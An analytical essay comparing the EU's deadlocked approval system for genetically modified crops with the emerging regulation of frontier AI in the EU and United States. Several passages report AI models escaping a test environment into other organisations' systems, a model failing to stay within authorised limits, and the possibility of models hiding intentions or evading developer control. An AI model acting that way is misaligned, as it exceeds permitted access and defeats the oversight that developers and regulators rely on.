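The deadlock over crops depends on two rules. Nobody may sell a genetically modified crop until the authorities approve it, and governments vote on each application. Neither rule applies to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the EU and the United States, a developer can release a new model without asking a public authority for approval. Some other parts of the crop system exist in AI law, at least in outline.

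### Approval before sale

The EU's main law on AI is the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689. It distinguishes general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, from AI systems, which are the finished products companies build on them. Since August 2025, model developers have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

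Stricter duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. They must test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against hackers, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law.

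Developers carry out these duties themselves and do not have to wait for anyone's approval. A developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before selling a model there. The representative must verify that the developer has met its duties, and must resign and inform the Commission's AI Office if it has reason to think the developer has not. But the representative works for the developer and cannot approve or refuse the model.

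The AI Act requires outside approval for a small group of "high-risk" AI systems. These systems need a certificate from a notified body, a testing organisation that a government has designated, while most companies may assess their own high-risk systems. Of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can need a certificate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the AI Office responsible for these checks when the same company developed both the system and the underlying model. The AI Office must delegate the work to notified bodies, which check the system against technical requirements, and governments do not vote on the result.

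Companies do not have to pass even this check yet, because the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. It moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Lawmakers said they postponed the duties because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities. The new dates will not move automatically if the standards are late again.

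Delay therefore keeps a genetically modified crop off the market but leaves high-risk AI on sale. When the authorities were not ready for high-risk AI, lawmakers postponed the duties that apply to it. Most systems already on the market when those duties start will remain exempt until their design changes significantly.

### What the Commission can do after release

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can begin by requesting documents. If the documents are insufficient, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. *Article 92* of the AI Act allows the Commission to appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

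If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. The European Commission's *Article 93* also allows it to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

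The same news article describes the Commission as able to evaluate models before release. That goes further than the law, because nothing in Article 92 makes a release wait for an evaluation. The Commission does not claim such a power over models in testing either. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase unless a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market.

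That exception refers to a real case from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The models broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the Commission asked both companies for more information after finding their voluntary explanations insufficient. Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts most research and testing before a model goes on sale.

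So far, the Commission has used its new powers only to request information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October it had announced no breaches or penalties. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. Four months of information requests are too little evidence to tell whether the Commission would order a popular model off the market.

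### Scientific opinions and committee votes

The AI Act's closest equivalent to EFSA is a scientific panel of independent experts, whose members include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, and the AI Office may then investigate. The panel does not have to examine every model, and a developer can release a model without the panel's opinion. The AI Office has already followed the panel's advice in questioning OpenAI and Anthropic.

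The AI Act also has a committee of member-state representatives. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 98 Committee Procedure* reproduces the clause, which applies Regulation 182/2011, the same comitology rules that govern votes on crops. The committee votes on general rules that the Commission drafts, including these:

- how the AI Office evaluates models and selects outside experts
- how regulatory sandboxes work, in which companies test AI systems under official supervision
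- common rules for model developers, or for labelling AI-generated content, if a voluntary code of practice proves inadequate

Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes a current example, a draft regulation on model evaluations and the procedure for fines, on which the Commission has consulted the public. If the governments failed to agree on such a draft, they could delay the rules for inspecting models. But they would not keep a model off the market, because the committee does not approve individual models, and the Commission decides whether to restrict one.

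The Omnibus removed one committee vote. Previously, the Commission could make a code of practice generally valid in the EU if the committee approved it. Lawmakers dropped this step because the codes have limited legal effect, and the Commission now assesses them itself after consulting the AI Board.

The definition of systemic risk follows a different procedure. The Commission can change the computing threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. The Council needs a qualified majority to object, so governments that are too divided to reach one could not block the change.

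### National bans

A member state can ban farmers from growing an authorised crop, but the AI Act gives it no similar right over a general-purpose model. Only the Commission enforces the Act's rules for these models, and a national authority can only ask it to act. Since the Omnibus, the AI Office also has sole responsibility for overseeing most AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model, including the best-known chatbots. If a national authority suspects a breach, the AI Office must say within four months whether it will take up the case.

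National authorities have more power over other high-risk systems. They can order a company to remove a risk even when its system complies with the AI Act. This power resembles the safeguard clause for crops. The Commission then decides whether the national measure was justified, so governments cannot vote to protect each other's measures as they did with crop bans.

National authorities can still act under other laws. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 on privacy grounds, and the AI Act does not remove such powers.

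The AI Act's prohibitions apply across the EU. The newest one took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban also covers a general image generator if users could foreseeably make such images with it and it lacks reasonable safeguards. The developer must judge before release whether the safeguards are reasonable, and the authorities can challenge that judgement only afterwards.

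### Growing demands for evidence

Under the AI Act, developers can be required to provide more evidence without a new law. They must test models with systemic risk using methods that reflect "the state of the art", so their duties expand as testing improves. The Commission can also use delegated acts to add to the list of required documents. A developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

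EFSA's requirements grew too, but a crop stays off the market while the applicant answers EFSA's questions. An AI developer keeps its model on sale while it answers the AI Office, so heavy demands could take up money and staff time but would not by themselves delay a release.

### American state laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 provides for outside audits of developers from 2028. Like EFSA's assessments of crops, these audits are an outside check, but they do not license models for release.

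California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have allowed private bodies chosen by the state to certify AI products, and given certified developers some protection against injury lawsuits. Certification would have been voluntary, so a developer could still have released its model without it. Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed a state register of AI auditors.

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Signing was voluntary, and no court can enforce the accord.

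### Federal action and proposed laws

By mid-October 2026 Congress had not passed a federal AI law and was out of session until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. But The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic halted access to two frontier models on 12 June because of government restrictions under export control law, which normally limits the transfer of sensitive technology abroad. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. A government can therefore take a model off the market without an approval gate, at least for a few weeks.

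Several proposals would give the government a more explicit power to stop a model:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would allow it to halt the deployment of dangerous models. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, gives its number as H.R. 9925.
- A bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).
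- A Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would give the government a narrower power to block models. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

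Under Anthropic's draft, only the Department of Commerce could seek a suspension, and a federal judge in Washington would have to order it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that outside evaluators would review developers regularly and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has an interest in a high threshold, since the law would apply to its own models.

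These proposals would all reverse the crop system's default, because a model would stay on the market unless the government or a judge blocked it. The published accounts of them describe no requirement to get a licence before training or releasing a model.

Two proposals from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal come closer to an approval system. Their 2023 framework for AI legislation would have an independent body license developers of advanced models. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025, would bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Developers would not need to pass the tests, so deployment would not depend on a regulator's approval. Congress has passed neither proposal.

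### Developers' own release decisions

For now, developers decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, with "Critical" the most severe. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and two days later it began releasing the model. Crossing the threshold did not block the release, but it led OpenAI to restrict access. Astra went first to a limited set of organisations. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers can use its full abilities in that field.

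Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI also called that month for safety cases before frontier training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. This would be another internal check if developers judged their own safety cases, but an approval gate if a public authority had to accept them. That gate would come earlier than the EU's gate for crops, because it would apply before the product existed.

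These decisions resemble regulatory approval in that someone examines a product and can refuse to release it. But a company can change its own standards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and it no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over competitors. A company's refusal also doesn't bind its rivals, whereas the EU's rules apply to every company that wants to sell seed there.

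Developers also have more reason than officials to err towards release. An official has most to fear from approving a harmful product, while a developer loses revenue as soon as it holds back a model, and part of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on outsiders. A serious incident could still drive away a developer's customers and bring lawsuits. Developers can act much faster than a public authority because they already have the test results and need nobody else's vote.

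The table shows which parts of the crop system had an equivalent that applied to frontier AI in December 2026, and which are due to have one later. It also includes the withdrawal of products already on sale, since the EU can take emergency measures against an authorised crop.

| Part of the crop system | EU | United States | Legal source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | Absent for models; partial for a few high-risk systems from December 2027 | Absent | AI Act, Articles 43 and 75 |
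| Scientific opinion | Partial: experts may raise an alert but need not assess each model | Absent at federal level; partial in Illinois from 2028 | AI Act, Articles 90 and 92; Illinois SB 315 |
| Political vote | Partial: on general rules, not on single models | Absent | AI Act, Article 98; Regulation 182/2011 |
| National or state bans | Absent for models under the AI Act; partial for high-risk systems once their duties apply | Absent for models | AI Act, Articles 82 and 88 |
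| Growing evidence demands | Partial: duties can grow but do not delay release | Partial: state reporting duties | AI Act, Articles 53 and 55; California SB 53; New York RAISE Act from January 2027 |
| Withdrawal after sale | Present | Partial: through export controls | AI Act, Article 93; US export control law |

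## Whether frontier AI would end in the same deadlock

Frontier AI could reach the same deadlock as genetically modified crops only if a government required developers to get approval before releasing models. Writers who have considered such a requirement disagree about what would follow, and not all of them are comparing AI with crops.

### Who makes the comparison

In 2018 the physicist Jim Al-Khalili, soon to be president of the British Science Association, warned that AI could face a public backlash like the one against modified crops, according to City A.M.'s *Top scientist warns that artificial intelligence could suffer a ‘backlash’*. The title of another article, *Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance*, also makes the comparison.

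*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett's essay for a debate on pausing AI, estimates a 10–50% chance of legal restrictions that would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years and have no fixed end date. Governments might ban it outright, as many have banned human cloning. They might extend a temporary pause, as Germany did after its three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011. Or they might keep adding requirements until hardly anyone could meet them, which he thinks partly explains why American nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990. Barnett does not mention crops, but the third route resembles the EU's record on GM cultivation, which is legal but almost absent.

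Barnett also argues that a worldwide pause probably couldn't last more than a few decades without a global police state, because any country that broke it could become immensely rich. One reader replied that governments would give up the pause before accepting such a state. The history of GM crops doesn't settle this dispute, because it shows that one region can keep a product out of its own fields for decades while other countries use it, but not that countries could jointly stop developing one.

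Adam Thierer's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) argues against making precaution the default in AI policy. Thierer, a long-time advocate of letting innovators act without prior permission, says that approval rules prevent people from learning by trial and error. He also criticizes "vetocracy", a political system with so many veto points that little gets done. The crop votes support his criticism of vetocracy more than his criticism of precaution, since the EU approves new foods and pesticides under the same precautionary principle. Thierer accepts strict controls where harm could be catastrophic or irreversible, and gives autonomous weapons as an example. His argument therefore leaves open whether such controls should apply to the most capable AI models.

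In *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI*, Charlie Harrison (2023) studied the crop protests as a possible model for slowing AI. He spent 70–80 hours on the history and surveyed six historians, and he disclosed that he had joined AI protests. He found that even small protests worked in the 1990s, when BSE and the cloning of Dolly the sheep had alarmed the public, protesters had allies in government, and countries could act alone. Activists also destroyed trial plots, which made research more expensive. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, although the moratorium must have contributed.

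Harrison concluded that protests were unlikely to bring about an American pause soon, mainly because no party in power wanted one. He also doubted that boycotts would stop AI developers, who were not counting on short-term profits and gave many models away.

Two of his observations are now out of date. In 2023 he thought AI companies probably spent no more on lobbying than the biotech industry had, which was over $140 million in the United States between 1998 and 2003. AI companies are now spending hundreds of millions of dollars on the 2026 midterm elections, according to Entrepreneur's *Americans are furiously rebelling against AI*. This spending makes strict rules less likely. But critics of AI also have more prominent political allies now, including Senator Josh Hawley, who says people feel "under siege", and that support makes strict rules more likely.

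In a 2026 GeekWire article, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni expects resistance to AI-written text to fade as he believes resistance to modified food did. He argues that people cannot tell the product from the alternative, that it is cheap, and that voluntary labels serve the minority who object. His best evidence comes from the United States, where herbicide-tolerant varieties covered 96% of soybean land by 2025. For Europe, he cites a fall in concern about modified food from 63% in 2005 to 27% in 2019, but the survey question changed between those years. Consumer acceptance also does not end a deadlock by itself. Europeans buy meat from animals raised on modified feed, yet the application to keep growing MON810 is still undecided.

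Lawyers have started to use crop cases in arguments about AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites a 2003 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, *Monsanto Agricoltura Italia*, to argue that precaution can justify restrictions on AI products. The judgment allows restrictive measures when studies cannot settle whether a risk exists but real harm remains likely if it does. In the later Fidenato case, the Court rejected an emergency ban based on precaution alone because the authorised crop had already passed a full assessment. The developer of an AI model released without an official assessment would not have that defence.

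### Four premises

The argument that an approval gate for AI would lead to a deadlock rests on four premises:

1. People can see the harm from an approved model and blame those who approved it.
2. The benefits of a blocked model are spread among many people, who do not know what they are missing.
3. Politicians vote after the experts have given their opinion, and they answer to voters.
4. Officials and ministers pay no penalty for delay.

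If all four are true, a minister's safest choice is to leave every application undecided, however good the test results are.

Opposition to modified crops grew without any proven illness from an approved crop, whereas AI has already had real incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. These happened during testing, so a rule requiring approval before sale would not have prevented them. They would still make a minister more nervous about voting to approve the next model.

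Public opinion has also turned negative, at least in the United States. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, reported by Solis (2026), 22% felt very negative about AI and only 5% very positive. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) lists worries about jobs, electricity prices, the environment and the rich getting richer. Safety tests on a model cannot address these worries, so a favourable expert opinion might change as few votes as EFSA's opinions have. The first premise fits AI at least as well as it fits crops.

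**Scattered benefits.** Modified crops offered European shoppers almost no benefit they could notice, whereas AI products have over a billion users. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, downloads of virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, rose by 400%, according to Harrison. If a government took away a popular model, users would complain at once. This difference makes a deadlock less likely for AI.

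It counts for less when a government holds back a new model, because users keep the ones they already have. They cannot miss abilities they have never tried, just as farmers cannot measure the harvest from a seed they never planted. People can also use AI without feeling better off. *Artificial Debates* cites paired Pew surveys in which 76% of AI experts, but only 24% of the public, expected AI to benefit them personally. A writer in *Reason* argues that developers have concentrated on tools that help companies cut costs. The second premise is therefore weak when a government withdraws an existing model, but fairly strong when it refuses to approve a new one.

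The premise of **a political vote** is false for AI at present, because no committee of governments votes on individual models. This matters a great deal, since American politicians did not vote on each crop, and approvals there continued despite public doubts. If the EU introduced approval for models and used its standard committee rules, it could face the same voting problem. In the Pew surveys, 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 11% of the public, which suggests how far experts and voters might diverge.

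An approval system can deadlock even without a vote. In Barnett's nuclear example, an agency can block a technology by making further demands. This becomes gridlock if the agency keeps adding demands so that it never has to decide.

The crop record supports the premise that delay carries no penalty when the decision is about cultivation, but not when it is about imports. The General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on maize 1507, and the application to grow it is still undecided. But when traces of an unapproved maize threatened feed supplies in 2009, the Commission authorised that maize within months.

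Delaying AI could harm governments' interests more than delaying GM crops did, because many governments see AI as a strategic race. Harrison notes that crops had little geopolitical importance. Testbiotech (2026) fears that rivalry between the United States, China and the EU will lead governments to accept the risks of combining AI with genetic engineering. If so, competition would tend to produce weak rules rather than deadlock. The American restrictions that led Anthropic to halt access to two models in June 2026 lasted less than three weeks, although one case cannot show that competition ended them.

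The race may protect American models less in Europe. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a European government that delays a model mainly hurts foreign companies and its own users. The same was true of many crops. If European businesses came to depend on new models as livestock farmers depend on imported soy, the Commission would have the same reason to approve them after a failed vote. Models would then be more likely to be approved slowly than not at all.

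American data centres already fit the four premises better than AI models do. Residents can see the building and fear higher electricity bills, most users live elsewhere, local officials often vote on the project, and much of the harm from delay falls on people outside the area. Data Center Watch counted 48 projects, worth $156 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in 2025, according to Entrepreneur. Another 20 were cancelled in the first quarter of 2026. The count combines refusals and delays, so it measures opposition rather than gridlock, but it shows that local politics can slow AI even where no law requires approval of the models.

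### Borders, safety records and irreversible harm

A government can inspect a maize field, but it can hardly watch every person who uses a foreign model over the internet. People can also download some models and run them on their own computers. A national block would therefore be hard to enforce, which makes a lasting one less likely. Formal approvals could still deadlock. Large companies would obey the law and keep an unapproved model off the market, while individuals found ways around the rule.

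A block on development would also weaken as computing gets cheaper. Barnett notes that the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. Even an international ban that raised hardware costs by 1,000% might therefore hold developers back for only about a decade. Better training methods would shorten that time.

Frontier AI's shorter safety record is a reason to expect a deadlock. Regulators have more than two decades of experience with MON810, and EFSA compares each new crop with a conventional counterpart. The closest counterpart to a new AI model is its predecessor, but developers build the new model to do things the old one could not, so the old model's record is a limited guide to the new one's safety.

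Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* why general-purpose models are hard to test. An evaluator can check a system built for one task, such as predicting whether a borrower will repay, against past cases with known outcomes. The test has a clear target, covers the inputs the system will receive, and gives other evaluators the same result. A general-purpose model has no single task, so evaluators test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with questions that barely resemble real use.

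Barnett adds that a model might hide its intentions even under close examination. He doubts that developers could prove a system safe within decades if the law required proof. In 1999, seven European governments demanded similarly impossible proof that genetically modified crops had no adverse effect. A law that permitted an acceptable level of risk would avoid this problem, but ministers would still have to agree on that level.

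Wang and colleagues prefer to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the models themselves. That would let authorities use clearer tests, such as whether a recruitment system discriminates. But it would do less about incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened before anyone had put the models to an ordinary use.

The weak evidence also makes delay easier to defend. Delay is gridlock if it continues after EFSA has answered every question about a crop. But an authority that waits for better tests of an AI model may simply be careful, because nobody can yet measure what the model might do. Delay would therefore be a less reliable sign of gridlock for AI than for crops.

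Irreversible harm strengthens the case for waiting. If a government withdraws a maize variety, farmers can plant another the next year, though some genes may have spread. A developer cannot recall a model that people have already copied, and nobody can undo a large loss of life. A made-up example shows how the calculation works. Suppose a year's delay costs €10 billion in lost benefits, and a dangerous model would cause €10 trillion in permanent harm. If the year's tests were certain to reveal the danger, waiting would be worthwhile when the chance of danger is above:

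€10 billion ÷ €10 trillion = 0.1%

If the tests would reveal only half of the dangerous models, the threshold doubles to 0.2%. If they would reveal none, waiting for them has no value. So the case for waiting depends on both how bad the harm could be and whether the tests are improving.

Delay can also do irreversible harm. Barnett points out that AI might speed up cures, and people who die waiting cannot benefit from them. Both kinds of loss are hard to measure, but an official is more likely to be blamed for a disaster than for a late cure. This difference is therefore a reason to expect deadlock, and also the best reason to have an approval gate.

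### Approval times and the pace of AI

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into a Capabilities Index that ranks AI models. The median time a model spends at the top is about seven weeks, or 49 days. The average EU crop approval took 1,763 days:

1,763 ÷ 49 ≈ 36 turns at the top

Faster parts of the crop system would also be slow by this standard:

| Wait | Days | Turns at the top |
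|---|---|---|
| Average EU crop approval, 1996–2015 | 1,763 | 36 |
| Soybean MON 94637, application to authorisation | 860 | 18 |
| MON 94637, EFSA's published opinion to authorisation | 222 | 4.5 |
| EFSA's six-month target for an opinion | 183 | 3.7 |

The political stage of approval for one uncontroversial soybean would thus last long enough for four leading models to be superseded. If GPT-4 had entered a queue of average length on the day OpenAI released it in March 2023, it would leave the queue in January 2028.

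The figure of 36 is approximate, because a few models may hold the top place for much longer than the median, and fewer than 36 would then lead during the wait. A model also stays useful after it loses the lead. And if every developer faced the same wait, none would lose its time in the lead to a rival. Users would instead always have models almost five years old, while people in countries without the gate used newer ones.

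The number of pending applications would also grow. If only models that topped the index needed approval, and a new one did so every 49 days, about 36 applications would be under review at any time, compared with the 19 crop applications EFSA was assessing in 2024. Most frontier models never top the index but might still need approval, so the queue could be much longer.

The EU requires separate approval for a stacked crop, which combines several genetic modifications, even when it has already approved each one. AI developers update their models after release, and other companies can adapt them without knowing how the original developer built them. If every updated or adapted version counted as a new product, no authority could keep up.

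Approving frontier AI models one by one, at anything like the pace of crop approvals, is therefore unworkable. An authority would have to review only large changes in ability, approve a developer's safety procedures instead of each model, or start its review before training ends. *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the 2023 debate on pausing AI, describes David Manheim's proposal for an agency that would fast-track small models and minor new uses and examine frontier models closely. This would shorten the queue, but it would not speed up approval of the models most likely to cause controversy.

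Starting the review early is more promising. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that companies plan and check a large training run long in advance. A regulator could examine the security plan and the planned tests then, but it would still need the finished model to find out what the model can do.

### The opposite forecast

Rules for frontier AI could also be too weak, or serve the companies they are meant to control. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock expect AI to be unusually difficult to regulate, even compared with earlier new technologies, partly because experts are bad at forecasting technological change. A regulator that cannot predict what the next model will do may have to rely on the developer's account.

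Industry already influences the rules. Harrison reports that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act during negotiations, and that several of OpenAI's proposed amendments reached the final text. He also cites a general study of lobbying that found companies got their way 89% of the time in the United States and citizens' groups 40%, while in Europe both succeeded about 60% of the time. If that pattern holds for AI, regulatory capture is a greater danger in the United States than in the EU.

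An approval requirement for frontier AI could lead to regulatory capture as well as delay. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that creating bottlenecks in AI development could block benefits, concentrate the industry and invite regulatory capture. The crop system shows how this could happen, because a dossier costing millions of euros is a smaller obstacle for Bayer than for a university. An expensive approval process for AI could likewise leave large developers waiting and keep small ones from applying at all.

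A deadlock could also follow a period of weak rules. If light oversight failed to prevent a serious accident, lawmakers might rush to create a strict approval process before anyone had agreed what evidence should be enough to pass it. European governments demanded a stop to crop approvals in 1999 partly because they thought the existing rules were inadequate. The EU then adopted stricter rules, but more than two decades later its farmers are still allowed to grow only one modified crop.

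### Signs that a deadlock is forming

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* sketches how an approval gate could develop in steps. Developers would first have to notify the government of a large training run, then submit evidence that the run is acceptably safe, and finally wait for permission. Only the last step creates a gate, so a law that reached it would be the earliest sign. Later signs would include:

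- Ministers or government representatives vote on individual models after the experts have reported.
- The law sets a deadline for a decision, but nothing happens when the authority misses it.
- Governments vote the same way on models with very different test results, or abstain without asking for more evidence.
- The authority requires a test for every model although its own experts say the test is useful only in some cases, as happened with the 90-day rat studies.
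- A temporary suspension is renewed without new findings or a stated condition for ending it.
- Applications stay open for months after a favourable expert opinion, and nobody has asked the developer for anything.
- Developers release models elsewhere and stop applying, and say in their applications or company records that they expect no answer.

The unanswered applications would be the strongest evidence of gridlock, because they rule out missing data as the reason for the delay. A drop in applications would be the weakest, since developers may stay away because of copyright law, taxes or a small market. If the authority refused a model in writing, named the risk and explained what evidence would change its decision, that would be evidence against gridlock, even if it refused many models.
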